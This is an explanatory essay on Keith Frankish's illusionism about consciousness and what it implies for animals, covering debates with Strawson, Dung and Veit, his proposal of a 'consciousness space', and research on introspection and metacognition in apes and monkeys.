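# Keith Frankish on animal consciousness and which creatures have the illusion

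## What Frankish says is an illusion, and what he says is real

Keith Frankish is a British and Greek philosopher of mind and an honorary professor at the University of Sheffield. He is a leading defender of illusionism, the view that conscious experiences lack the private, felt qualities many philosophers ascribe to them. According to illusionism, people believe in those qualities because of how the brain tracks its own activity.

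The view matters for animals because people who ask whether a crab or a dog is conscious usually grant that it reacts to injury, then ask whether it also has an inner feel that only it could know. Frankish thinks neither dogs nor humans have this inner feel, but he also thinks dogs feel pain. These claims seem contradictory at first, and the main difficulty in understanding him is seeing why he thinks they are consistent.

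### Nagel's bat

The best-known statement of the idea that Frankish rejects comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), Nagel wrote that an organism is conscious if and only if there is "something that it is like to be that ...". There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but humans cannot find out what. A person can imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight and perceiving the world through high-frequency sound. As The Ethics Centre's *Ethics Explainer* paraphrases the argument, she learns from this only what it would be like for her to be a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel claimed that even a complete account of what the bat's brain does would not capture what its experience is like, because the facts about this are accessible from only one point of view. He did not deny that the experience depends on the brain.

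Philosophers call these supposed what-it-is-like qualities phenomenal properties, or qualia. Frankish calls the belief that experiences have them phenomenal realism. Realists typically add that we know our own phenomenal properties by direct acquaintance, meaning that we are aware of them as they really are, without relying on a mental representation.

Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, describes pain both in functional terms, meaning what it does, and in phenomenal terms, meaning how it feels. In functional terms, pain is an enormously complex reaction to harmful stimuli. The heart races, attention fixes on one part of the body, calm thought becomes difficult, and the sufferer wants relief. In phenomenal terms, pain is simply an awful quality that the sufferer is immediately aware of and that is distinct from all those reactions. Realists accept the functional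 description but think it leaves out this quality. Frankish thinks a complete functional description would leave nothing out.

Frankish uses "functional state" to mean any state that we can define by the role it plays, and the definition can include fine neural detail if that detail makes a causal difference. He is not reducing pain to an input such as damage and an output such as a yelp.

### Looking for the trick

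In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), the article that gave the view its name, Frankish compares phenomenal properties with psychokinesis. If someone appeared to move objects by thought alone, we could accept that the power was real and revise physics to include psychic forces. We could also accept the effect but look for a known force that causes it, such as electromagnetism, or we could suspect a trick and try to find out how it was done. Dualists take the first approach to consciousness, adding something non-physical to the scientific picture. Most physicalists take the second, trying to identify phenomenal properties with physical properties of the brain. Frankish takes the third, treating phenomenal properties as an illusion and trying to explain how it arises.

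One of his reasons is a debunking argument. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning any UFO, then the belief is no evidence that UFOs exist. Even many realists accept that physical processes alone could explain everything people say about their phenomenal properties. Some of them appeal to zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without phenomenal properties. A zombie would insist that it had these properties as firmly as we do. Frankish concludes that our own conviction is no evidence that we have them.

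This argument works best against realists who take the properties to be non-physical. Against physicalist realists, Frankish needs a different one. He asks what is left of a "feel" once it is no longer private, intrinsic or ineffable, and he doubts that they can answer. A realist who claims direct acquaintance with her feels will resist both arguments, because she thinks she never inferred the feel from anything, so there is no inference to debunk. Frankish replies that nobody can think about a feel, remember it or report it without representing it, and representations can be wrong. He admits in *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to commentators on the article, that this will not persuade a philosopher who has already given up physicalism. That seems right, and the disagreement probably rests on whether to accept physicalism.

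An illusionist has to describe conscious experience in functional terms and explain why it seems to have phenomenal properties. Frankish calls the second task the illusion problem. It replaces the "hard problem" of how a brain could produce phenomenal properties.

Frankish calls the features people pick up on when they talk about feels quasi-phenomenal properties. They are real, physical features of an experience that introspection (our access to our own current mental states) misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for instance, is whatever property of a visual state typically triggers the representation of a reddish feel. That property isn't reddish at all, and it may be messy and complicated.

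### From a burn to a simple quality

Frankish's own solution to the illusion problem starts with an organism's reactions. Touching a hot pan, for example, sets off a huge wave of adjustments in the systems that control attention, expectation, motivation, emotion and much else. These adjustments change the organism's whole orientation to the world, and their pattern embodies what the burn means for the organism. None of this requires the organism to know anything about its own mind.

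In humans, he suggests, a further set of brain systems monitors the pattern. Information about its own reactions is very useful to a reflective, social creature, which can then deliberately seek out some experiences, avoid others and tell its companions about both. It does not need the detail for this, so the monitoring systems build a simplified model that registers little more than the stimulus's overall impact. Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary that he checked in September 2025, gives its current name, the "reactivity schema".

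Higher-level thought receives the schema, not the full pattern. The schema has no separate parts for the many adjustments it summarises, so a person who attends to her pain can't pick them out. She seems to find one simple, awful quality that makes her recoil, but she actually has a rough representation of the recoiling.

Frankish borrows a comparison from Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher on whose work he builds. A computer screen shows files and folders, and a user can control the machine well by moving them around without knowing anything about its circuits. Nothing inside the machine looks like a folder. Dennett called this a "user illusion" and thought that our picture of our own minds was another. But he stressed that the brain has no inner viewer to play the part of the user. The model of the pain influences many other brain systems, none of them conscious or clever, and only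 the organism as a whole undergoes the illusion. Frankish expects even convinced illusionists to go on feeling inclined to believe in phenomenal properties, much as a visual illusion persists after someone has explained it.

There is still little evidence for this account. Frankish says only that he suspects monitoring systems of this kind evolved, and in the 2024 paper he describes no experiment that isolates them. Other illusionists do not agree on the mechanism either. In *Illusionism and the distortion thesis*, Gorbachev and Frankish (2025) use three dimensions to distinguish eight ways introspection might distort what it represents, but they do not argue for any one of them. One can accept that phenomenal properties are an illusion and still doubt that the reactivity schema explains it.

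The word "illusion" is also ambiguous, and Frankish clarified it in 2016 after the neuroscientist Michael Graziano objected that consciousness is better described as a useful caricature of something real. Frankish agreed that introspection produces a caricature, and that the caricature is not a fault in the system. But he held that people also judge, based on the caricature, that they are acquainted with an inner world of intrinsic qualities, and that this judgement is mistaken. Attending to a toothache is not enough to produce the judgement. A person must first have certain ideas about minds and appearances, although Frankish points out that these ideas are common and that children invent some of them for themselves.

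### Does this deny that anyone is in pain?

In *A hundred years of consciousness*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (2019) calls the rejection of phenomenal properties "the Denial". He argues that if the Denial is true, there is no suffering anywhere, in spite of torture, bereavement and depression. He counts functionalism as a form of the Denial, so the argument applies to Frankish's positive account of experience as well as his rejection of phenomenal properties.

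Frankish replies with two episodes from the history of science. Hippocrates proposed that epilepsy, the "sacred disease", was not a divine affliction, but he still accepted that epileptics had seizures. Twentieth-century biologists gave up the idea of a vital force, but they still believed that living things were alive. In both cases, people had held a false theory of a real phenomenon. Frankish holds that pain is also real, and that phenomenal realism is a false theory of it.

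Strawson objects that this only attaches an old word to a new thing. He says Dennett "looking-glasses" the word "consciousness" when he affirms that consciousness exists, using it in a way that excludes what nearly everyone means by it. Frankish does not dispute that many people may think of consciousness as irreducibly subjective, meaning accessible to its owner alone, and his own theory predicts that they will. But many people once thought of epilepsy as a visitation from the gods, and their belief did not make divine visitation part of what epilepsy is.

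The comparison holds only if realists and illusionists are talking about the same thing, as Hippocrates and his opponents were, who could all point to a person having a seizure. Frankish therefore gives examples of what he calls paradigm conscious states. If somebody punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and has learned to call pain. People enter other such states when they look at a ripe banana or taste Marmite. An injured, whimpering dog is in one too, and Frankish says that only a philosopher could seriously doubt it. People can recognise these states, in themselves and often in other creatures, without any theory of what they are. Realists and illusionists disagree about whether the states have an irreducibly subjective aspect, but neither side has to deny that the dog is in pain.

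This seems to answer the accusation of changing the subject. It does not show which side is right, and Frankish allows that illusionists may have a deeply flawed view of what pain is. A realist can also insist that what the punch picks out, first and most obviously, is a feel. Tom Clark makes a similar point in an online exchange with Frankish, *Phenomenal Consciousness*. Clark argues that people describe redness and pain as qualities before they have any theory of them, and that it is hard to see where they got the idea if nothing qualitative ever appeared to them. Frankish answers that nothing is wrong with everyday talk about feelings, which picks out something real, the pattern of reactions. On this view, looking for the feel as a separate item is like looking for a university separate from all its buildings. The reply is neat, but it will satisfy Clark only if someone solves the illusion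 problem by showing in detail how a model with no qualities in it produces so strong a belief in them, which nobody has done yet.

If a whimpering dog is one of the examples that fix what the word "pain" refers to, then a theory that implies dogs feel nothing contains a mistake. This method helps much less with creatures whose pain people cannot recognise on sight, and Frankish himself says that we draw a blank with insects.

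### What changed between 2016 and 2024

Frankish has changed how he describes the supposed properties. In 2016 he stressed that they were anomalous, meaning radically inexplicable within our established scientific worldview. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, he writes that he has come to see irreducible subjectivity as the central issue. The change matters because a better science might explain properties that are anomalous today, but a science that relies on shared observation cannot study a property that only its owner can ever detect.

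The newer wording also bears on Nagel's bat. Zoologists cannot study an irreducibly subjective side of the bat's experience, but if there is no such side, they can study all that is left, which is what the bat is sensitive to and how it responds. Frankish is happy to call these sensitivities and responses subjective. Every organism, he says, has perceptual capacities that evolution and experience have fitted to the things that matter to it, and its own cluster of responses to those things. In his view, these capacities and responses together give it a perspective that no other creature quite shares.

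Frankish did not discuss animals in the 2016 article, but he made a few remarks about "creatures". He proposed that experiences are like something for a creature if it mentally represents them to itself, and that the experiences of a creature with no introspective representations would not, in this sense, be like anything. He also reported the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's view that an inner "magic show" gives the creatures that have it a new interest in their own existence and, in humans, leads to belief in a soul. The phrase "in humans" suggests that other animals might have the show too, but Frankish did not take this up. In his reply to commentators he went a little further, though he described his account as very sketchy. He said that to be a conscious subject is to be a system that represents its own mental activity and uses those representations to adjust that activity.

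Taken alone, these remarks would exclude any animal that cannot introspect. But by 2024 Frankish was saying plainly that consciousness consists in the states that introspection monitors, and that a creature can have those states without monitoring them.

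## Why an animal can be conscious without having the illusion

For Frankish, an animal can be conscious without having the illusion. Someone who has just learned that he is an illusionist may instead conclude that few or no nonhuman animals are conscious. They may reason that consciousness is an illusion, that a creature must observe its own mind and misdescribe what it finds to have the illusion, and that few animals can do this, perhaps none besides humans.

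For Frankish, the illusion is the supposed private quality of an experience, not the experience itself. On his 2024 view, consciousness consists in first-order states, such as seeing a predator or being in pain, whether or not the creature monitors them. He writes in a footnote that the monitoring adds nothing phenomenal to these states and only disposes us to believe that they have a phenomenal side. Suppose a dog with a torn paw does no such monitoring. Its heart still races, its attention stays fixed on the paw, and it wants relief. On this view, these states are the dog's pain, even though it has no beliefs about them.

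Frankish thinks many animals are probably conscious even though they do not conceive of their states as private inner properties, according to *Keith Frankish*, PRISM's summary of a podcast interview.

### The contrast with higher-order theories

This position is easily confused with higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. On these theories, a pain that an animal did not represent itself as having might still make it limp, but the pain would be unconscious. This requirement can exclude many animals. In *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, Leonard Dung (2022) reports that some higher-order theorists, such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers, have concluded that only humans and maybe some other primates are conscious.

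Like higher-order theories, Frankish's account has two parts, a state and something that monitors it. But higher-order theorists are typically realists, who think a state needs the monitor to have a phenomenal feel. Frankish thinks there is no feel, and he uses the monitor only to explain why people believe in one. If biologists showed that dogs cannot represent their own mental states, a higher-order theorist would have to conclude that dogs' pains are unconscious, while Frankish would conclude that dogs have no illusions about their pains.

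In 2016 Frankish suggested that some higher-order theories could be reformulated as illusionist ones. A theorist who did this would keep the monitor but drop the claim that it produces a feel. She would still have to decide whether to call the monitored state conscious by itself or only together with its monitor.

Frankish's remarks from 2016 pointed to the second option. In a line that Dung quotes, he identified our inner life with "a form of introspective self-awareness that creates the illusion of a rich phenomenology". In January 2017 he talked to Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that was trying to work out which beings deserve moral concern. According to the organisation's notes, *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish* (2017), he held that if illusionism is correct, the likely distribution of consciousness depends "almost entirely"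 on what constitutes the illusion. That sounds a lot like the tempting inference that we can learn which creatures are conscious by finding out which have the illusion.

It doesn't have to mean that. The same notes list sensory, affective, evaluative, cognitive and cultural components of the human illusion, describing some as evolutionarily ancient and others as distinctively human. A full account of the illusion would therefore cover both the old reactions and the mechanism that misrepresents them, and a zoologist could look for just the old reactions in a fish. The wording may not be Frankish's, since Open Philanthropy compiled the notes.

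The 2016 line is harder to reconcile with the 2024 paper, and Frankish seems to have changed his view of what consciousness is. But he has always held that creatures react, that some of them also monitor their reactions, and that none have phenomenal properties.

### Dung's argument

Dung's main target is a blunter worry, which has nothing to do with introspection. Illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. This looks like the most sceptical answer anyone could give to the distribution question, the question of which creatures are conscious, because it excludes humans along with everything else. Dung counts as a sceptic anyone who thinks we are unjustified in calling all mammals, most birds, many fish and some cephalopods conscious. He argues that illusionism gives such a sceptic no help:

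1. The answer to the distribution question has significant implications for how much to value the well-being of different animals.
2. If illusionism is true, the answer to the question "which creatures have phenomenal consciousness?" has no such implications.
3. So if illusionism is true, the distribution question is not about phenomenal consciousness.
4. The distribution question is about either phenomenal consciousness or quasi-phenomenal properties, the real features behind the illusion.
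5. So if illusionism is true, the distribution question is about quasi-phenomenal properties.

Illusionism leaves open which animals have quasi-phenomenal properties. An illusionist has to go and look, like everybody else.

Most of the dispute will be over step 2. One might object that if nothing has phenomenal consciousness, then suffering doesn't matter, which would be an ethical implication of illusionism. Dung replies, following Muehlhauser, that our judgements about pain never depended on a theory of it. A person whose foot hurts judges, roughly, that whatever this is, it is really bad. That judgement applies to whatever pain turns out to be, so if illusionism is true, it applied to a quasi-phenomenal state all along. Someone who is sure that only a genuine phenomenal feel could make pain bad will not accept this.

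Step 4 has a gap that matters more for animals. A sceptic could say that the distribution question is about which creatures have the illusion, or could accept that it is about quasi-phenomenal properties but hold that only creatures that introspect can have them. Dung considers the second possibility in a footnote. He thinks an animal might have quasi-phenomenal properties just by being in the kinds of perceptual, emotional and motivational states that introspecting creatures misrepresent as phenomenal, but he adds that the matter deserves further examination. His argument works well against the claim that no animal is conscious because nothing has qualia, but it has to be supplemented with Frankish's first-order account to answer the claim that consciousness requires introspection.

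### Imagining an introspective system

One could keep the link between consciousness and the illusion without requiring animals to have the illusion, by saying that a state is conscious if attaching a suitable introspective system to the creature would produce the illusion. A dog could then have conscious states without having such a system, just as a glass can be fragile without breaking.

The problem is the word "suitable". An engineer could attach a device to a thermostat that announced an indescribable glow whenever the heating came on. The device alone would produce the announcement, and few people would conclude that the thermostat had been conscious all along. To rule this out, we have to require that the attached system track something that was already there and rich enough, such as a broad pattern of reactions. But then the pattern is what matters, and the imaginary attachment adds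 little.

Frankish doesn't seem to need the idea that the illusion is what picks out experiences. In his exchange with Tom Clark, *Phenomenal Consciousness*, he doubted that he was committed to it. He thought that people recognise experiences directly, through introspective mechanisms of some kind.

Frankish still faces a version of the same problem, which is how similar a crab's state must be to human pain to count as pain. A description of human pain that includes its neural detail will fit only humans, while a coarse enough description will fit almost anything that avoids damage. Frankish responds by no longer looking for a cut-off.

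### Consciousness space

Frankish suggests exposing an animal to a standard range of stimuli and tracing its reactions to each in as much detail as necessary. This would give a functional profile of each experience. Researchers could combine these into an overall profile for the animal and locate it in the space of all possible profiles, which Frankish calls "consciousness space". They would then ask where a creature lies in this space instead of whether it is conscious. Some creatures would have such minimal profiles that we would hesitate to call them conscious, while others might have forms of consciousness much richer than ours.

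Frankish doesn't work through a comparison of two species, but a bat and a sea slug can illustrate how one might work. In the PRISM interview, he says we should find out which textures and surfaces the bat can tell apart by echolocation, which cues capture its attention, how those cues guide its flight and feeding, and how learning changes all of this. The sea slug *Aplysia* relies mostly on touch and chemical cues, and its eyes register little more than light and dark, so the bat is far ahead in perceptual discrimination.

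The gap may be narrower on evaluation, or how an animal sorts what happens to it into good and bad. An injured *Aplysia* recoils and may overreact to light touches for days. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Walter Veit finds the evaluative capacities of gastropods, the group that includes slugs and snails, rich enough to suggest that they might feel something. He still thinks they may turn out not to be conscious. A third dimension could be how an animal uses its past. A bat can return to a roost it remembers, whereas an injury affects the slug mainly by changing how strongly it reacts.

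None of this gives either animal a single score. It also wouldn't rank humans highest on every dimension, since bats are far better at echolocation. Frankish doesn't say how many dimensions to use, or how to compare a large difference on one with a small difference on another, so consciousness space is still a proposal for research and not yet a usable method.

The biologist Daichi Suzuki objects to profiles of this kind. He argues that placing *Aplysia* on a scale of evaluation doesn't show that it has any evaluative experience, because the scale has no threshold between conscious and unconscious. One could equally place *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on a scale of perceptual richness. Veit answers that he uses the profiles only to map differences among conscious animals.

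Frankish can't say that, because he doesn't think the profile measures some further thing that the animal might lack. He seems to have to put *Paramecium* near the edge of the map and insist that there is nothing left to ask about it. That is consistent, but Suzuki would probably feel that Frankish hadn't answered him.

Frankish notes that realists have also made detailed proposals for profiles. Realists and illusionists could run the same experiments on bats and draw the same charts. A realist would treat the charts as evidence about a hidden subjective world, while Frankish would treat them as a map of the bats' experience itself.

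A reviewer of his paper suggested that realists could do better than this by following the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne. If consciousness is a natural kind, some underlying property explains why its usual signs occur together, much as an infection explains a cluster of symptoms. Scientists could identify that property and test for it in animals that show few of the signs. Frankish doubts that consciousness is a natural kind. He replies that even if it is, the test would find a neural or functional property and would still leave open whether a private feel accompanies it.

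### Do realists need a sharp line?

Frankish's main argument for consciousness space is that realism requires a sharp boundary in nature. Realists can allow that some creatures have richer experiences than others, but on their view a creature either has an irreducibly subjective aspect, however faint, or it doesn't. Even panpsychists, who believe that elementary particles are conscious, need a boundary, because they usually deny that the particles in a rock combine into a larger consciousness as those in a brain do. If realists are right, consciousness appeared at a definite point in evolution, and it appears at a definite point in the development of each conscious animal. Sharp breaks are rare in biology, and Frankish finds it hard to think of a principled place for this one. He also thinks that searching for it is dangerous, because the search invites religious and political speculation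 about where the line falls.

Some realists can resist this objection. Dung cites the philosopher Michael Tye's argument that every broadly physical phenomenon has borderline cases. Suppose a realist is also a physicalist and thinks the feel of pain is a certain kind of brain activity. Some animals will have brain activity that is a borderline case of that kind, and she can say it is indeterminate whether they feel pain. Frankish would probably reply that she has given up on irreducible subjectivity, and ask how her view still differs from his. That is a fair question, but it is a different objection and doesn't require her to defend a sharp line.

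The argument works better against a realist like Nagel, who does accept irreducible subjectivity. It is hard to imagine a creature for which there is neither something it is like to be it nor nothing. But this is an intuition about feels, and illusionists have more reason than anyone to distrust such intuitions. Frankish can reply that the intuition is his opponent's and that he is only showing what follows from it.

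Illusionism doesn't guarantee a continuum either. Dung agrees that it makes a continuum more plausible, because consciousness on this view probably involves many different features, and some of them, such as certain emotional reactions, are very old. Almost any animal might then be conscious to some degree. But he treats this as an empirical question. If a single mechanism, perhaps one that broadcasts information across the brain, turned out to be responsible for most of what consciousness does, an illusionist could reasonably identify consciousness with that mechanism, and many animals might not have it.

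One could object that illusionists also draw a sharp line, between creatures that have the illusion and creatures that don't. Frankish answers that the illusion is not a substitute for phenomenal consciousness. A creature that introspects also reacts to its own states, and if it has the right concepts, these reactions may include the belief that its experiences have a private quality. He is willing to call this "introspective consciousness", and it does change where a creature lies in consciousness space. But introspection, like the other features that place a creature in that space, comes in different forms and grades, and a frightened animal that can't introspect is no less frightened. The belief in private qualities could still have appeared quite suddenly, for instance if it needs language, but on Frankish's view its appearance would not mark the beginning of consciousness.

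### Frankish and Veit on felt value

If consciousness doesn't begin with introspection, it may begin with a simple kind of good-or-bad evaluation, which Veit, a philosopher at the University of Reading, calls hedonic valence. In his book *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (2023), he traces consciousness to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when active, many-celled animals began to face complicated choices about what to do next. An animal that is both hungry and in danger, for example, has to compare feeding with fleeing. Veit argues that hedonic valence let these animals compare such options on a single scale. In his account, sensory experience, a sense of self and the unity of experience came later.

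Frankish (2026), in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change*, agrees with Veit that evaluation is the core of consciousness but objects to how Veit's currency is supposed to work. Veit writes of "a commanding sensation" and of a currency that is "felt", as if a state moved the animal to act because of how the state feels. Frankish thinks this brings back the private inner realm, which Dennett mocked as the "Cartesian Theatre", an inner stage where experiences appear to a self. On this reading, Veit has replaced the theatre with a bureau de change, where value appears, something feels it, and the animal reacts. This inner realm is small and simple, but that doesn't make it easier to explain.

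Positing an intrinsic feel would also undermine the evolutionary explanation. Natural selection acts only on effects, so any state with the right effects in the right context would have served the Cambrian animal equally well, with or without such a feel. Frankish asked Veit to explain how valenced states motivate action, including what causal powers they have and which systems use them.

In his reply, Veit denies that there is any private exchange. He writes that feeling bad is being in a coordinated regulatory state that holds the animal together for goal-directed behaviour. The state motivates the animal through its role in the neural processes that select actions. The feeling is identical with that role and has no extra power of its own. Veit leaves the details to research on how brains make decisions, but this is the kind of answer Frankish wanted.

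Veit, however, wants to keep the existing words. He points out that physicists changed what they meant by "energy" without inventing a new term, and that biologists who stopped believing in fixed species did not start calling lions "quasi-lions". He thinks Frankish is the one still influenced by Descartes, because Frankish lets his opponents decide what "qualia" means. In *What is consciousness?*, Veit adds that new vocabulary has not helped illusionists much, since critics still accuse them of explaining consciousness away. Strawson, for example, attacks what he calls "the Denial".

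The two now seem to agree about what goes on inside the animal. Frankish had even said he wouldn't object if Veit meant "feel" as a metaphor for what evaluative states do. But the comparison between the terms "phenomenal consciousness" and "energy" is not quite fair, because philosophers coined the first specifically to contrast it with anything functional, whereas nobody introduced "energy" as a name for something physics could never capture. Veit also allows that his theory is compatible with dualism, and even with qualia that motivate by their intrinsic nature. A dualist could therefore accept everything he says about the Cambrian and still ask why weighing up food and danger should feel like anything, which is the misunderstanding Frankish was worried about.

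Veit and Frankish would also handle the sea slug differently. Veit accepts that consciousness has no sharp boundary, just as there is none between gliding and flying, but he still wants to know which side the slug is on. Before confidently calling it conscious, he would want evidence that its way of life poses complex enough problems and that the slug trades off one motive against another. Frankish would want the same experiments but use the results to fill in the slug's profile.

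## Which animals might have the illusion

Frankish can fill in a sea slug's profile without deciding whether the slug has any view of its own experience. But some animals may have such a view, and some of those may be mistaken about their experience in the same way people are. It is hard to find out which, because most of the relevant experiments test for abilities an animal could have without having the illusion.

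Besides being in pain, the dog with the torn paw might represent its own pain and use that information to decide whether to join a chase. It might also sort its states into kinds, and so treat pain differently from hunger. It could do all this without having the illusion. To have the illusion, it would also have to characterise its pain as phenomenal and be inclined to believe that the pain is phenomenal. It probably can't form that belief if it has no concept of an inner state, or of the difference between how things seem and how they are.

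### What counts as introspection

François Kammerer, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, is an illusionist like Frankish. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) try to map the ways any creature could keep track of its own mind, instead of asking how humans do it. They define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing.

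The definition sets three conditions. The process must be about the creature's own current mental states, though the creature need not know they are mental. It must involve representation, which leaves room for error. And the information must be available to guide present behaviour, as when a person notices she is about to start an argument and leaves the room. A neuroscientist who learns about her own mind from a brain scan isn't introspecting, because she normally couldn't use the results in time.

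In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, the philosopher Daniel Stoljar says he thinks this is far too broad. He invents "bistrospection", a process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way that can guide its behaviour. Aliens who mistake an Indian restaurant for a rival group's fuel store are bistrospecting, and so is Stoljar when he looks for somewhere to eat on his phone, but studying one case would teach us little about the other. He would restrict introspection to conscious states, and to processes unlike those a creature uses to read other minds. A chimpanzee that worked out its own mood the way it works out a rival's would then not be introspecting.

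Stoljar may be right that no single science covers everything the definition includes, but his objection matters less to the search for the illusion. An animal that came to believe in private inner qualities would have the illusion whatever process produced the belief, and researchers with a narrow definition might miss some of those processes. Kammerer and Frankish chose a loose definition partly because they feared that a richer one would build in human assumptions. Their reply to Stoljar and the other commentators revises and extends the proposal. It closes *The Landscape of Introspection*, which reprints the exchange.

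### Mechanisms and repertoires

Kammerer and Frankish describe three ways introspective mechanisms can vary, one of which is how directly they track a mental state. A mercury thermometer responds directly to temperature, while a phone's weather app depends on a long chain of steps. To illustrate very indirect introspection, they imagine a creature that can't detect its own emotions but has a brain system that monitors its raised voice, its gestures and the frightened reactions of others. When these signs indicate anger, the system makes the creature see the color red.

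Mechanisms also vary in how conceptual their output is, from something like a sensation to something like a belief, and in how flexible they are. People can learn the social norms of a new culture and switch between those and their old ones, but they can't stop seeing a visual illusion by learning how it works. An introspective mechanism could be similarly flexible or inflexible.

The conceptual dimension probably matters most for the illusion. Kammerer and Frankish point out that a mechanism with sensation-like output can characterise states in only a limited range of ways. An animal might have one inner signal for pain and another for thirst but be unable to represent either state as private or indescribable.

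Kammerer and Frankish call the full set of distinctions and characterisations available to a mechanism its introspective repertoire. A mechanism can distinguish two kinds of state without characterising them, registering them only as this type and that type. It can also characterise them wrongly, as illusionists think the human mechanism does. Kammerer and Frankish think some mistakes might be useful to the animal.

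A creature might also have several introspective mechanisms, working together or separately. Philosophers disagree about how unified human introspection is. If a macaque has one mechanism for pain and an unconnected one for memory, it might have the illusion about its pains but not its memories.

### The chimpanzee and the phenomenalist

Kammerer and Frankish's main animal example is the chimpanzee. Since the late 1970s, psychologists have studied whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning some understanding of mental states and how they affect behaviour. Kammerer and Frankish take the evidence to show that a chimpanzee can represent another as seeing or wanting a banana that is really there. It does not seem able to represent another as wanting an absent banana, or as believing in one that doesn't exist.

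A chimpanzee that applies this understanding to others may not be able to apply it to itself. If it could, it would represent its seeing as a relation between itself and the banana, but not as having content that could be correct or incorrect. It could plausibly still distinguish states that register how things are, such as seeing, from states directed at changing them, such as wanting. Kammerer and Frankish leave open whether it would represent its states as phenomenal.

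People can arrive at the idea of a private quality by noticing that an experience can occur when its object is missing, as when someone dreams of a red door. A chimpanzee that could represent only relations to actual things couldn't arrive at the idea that way. But it might not need to, as we can see from an imaginary creature that Kammerer and Frankish call a "phenomenalist".

The phenomenalist is a creature with a single introspective mechanism, which uses only phenomenal concepts. It represents many of its internal states, each as a basic feel as distinct from the others as red is from green for us. By introspection, it can tell only that it is now in state X or state Y. It may learn from experience that X usually follows Y, or that X tends to occur near water, but it can't tell by introspection that one of these states is a belief and another a desire. If illusionists are right, this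 creature is more thoroughly deceived than any human, although it understands much less about its own mind. So an animal might lack most human ideas about the mind and still have something like the illusion.

The chimpanzee entry may also need revising. In a footnote, Kammerer and Frankish mention a 2016 study in which Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tested whether great apes expect others to act on false beliefs. The researchers showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked where they looked. In one film, a man saw someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the costumed figure left the scene. When the man came back, twenty of the thirty apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find the figure. That result alone could be chance, but in a second experiment, with boxes, the count was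 seventeen of twenty-two.

If these apes do represent false beliefs, they may have some idea of a mental state with content. But they were anticipating what a man in a film would do, and their glances don't show whether an ape can think of itself as mistaken, let alone whether it thinks of its experiences as private.

### What monkeys know about their own memories

Experiments on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own cognitive processes, come closer to introspection. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton reported one with two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test or skip it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and skipping earned an ordinary food pellet. On some trials the monkey had to take the test. Both monkeys scored better on tests they had chosen than on tests they couldn't avoid. When Hampton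 left out the picture at the start, so that there was nothing to remember, the monkeys skipped the test more often.

The natural interpretation is that the monkeys knew when they remembered. Peter Carruthers, a higher-order theorist, thinks first-order states alone can explain such results. Roughly, a monkey with a faint memory expects little from the test, so the certain pellet attracts it more. The weakness of the memory affects the choice, but the monkey doesn't have to represent the memory as weak. On this account, the monkey may still be weighing its options and not just repeating a trained response. Hampton made this explanation harder to apply by having the monkeys choose before they saw the test pictures, but he didn't rule it out. Kammerer and Frankish regard the general dispute as unsettled.

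The same difficulty affects an experiment on sight. In *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, the philosopher David Rosenthal describes how Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig (1995) tested three macaques that had lost the left primary visual cortex to surgery. In humans, such damage causes blindsight: patients deny seeing anything in the affected half of the visual field but guess well about what is there. The macaques had learned to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus appeared, or a separate spot if none had appeared. When the stimulus fell in the affected half, they touched the "nothing" spot if it was available. If the researchers had removed that option, the monkeys often touched the right place.

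The monkeys never chose "nothing" for stimuli on the healthy side, so Rosenthal infers that they saw those stimuli consciously, which on his theory means that they had thoughts about their own seeing. But a monkey that touches the "nothing" spot may be judging only that the screen is empty, which doesn't require thoughts about its own seeing. Frankish could treat the result as a useful finding about how two kinds of seeing differ in their effects, and include it in the macaque's profile.

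Better measurement might settle some of this. A timid monkey will skip more tests than a bold one, even if both track their memories equally well. In *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming argues that researchers need measures that separate introspective capacity from such response biases and from skill at the task itself. He thinks psychophysics, the quantitative study of how judgements depend on stimuli, can supply them.

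The usual starting point is signal detection theory. Dołęga explains it in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices* with an observer who has to say whether a light flashed. Her internal response varies from trial to trial, and the responses with and without a flash form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their means, d′, measures her sensitivity. The level at which she starts to answer "yes", c, measures her bias. Researchers can analyse confidence similarly, by measuring how well an animal's bets or refusals track its errors, separately from its general caution.

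### Why metacognition is not the illusion

If these methods worked, and everybody agreed that macaques represent the strength of their own memories, this would show that macaques introspect, but not that they have the illusion. A creature can represent a memory as strong without representing it as having a feel.

Kammerer and Frankish imagine a creature, the "controller", that introspects its states only as abilities to do things. Where a frightened human notices fear, a frightened controller notices that it can still run away but can no longer walk straight or talk back. In Hampton's experiment, a controller would register which tests it could pass and choose accordingly. Nothing in the monkeys' behaviour distinguishes them from controllers, which do not have the illusion.

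A very simple system can also succeed at betting tasks. Dołęga describes a model made of two small artificial neural networks. One learns to detect a stimulus, and the other compares the first network's input with its output and bets high or low on whether the first network was right. The bets closely match those of human subjects. Since the second network represents only how reliable the first one is, it cannot represent anything as private or ineffable.

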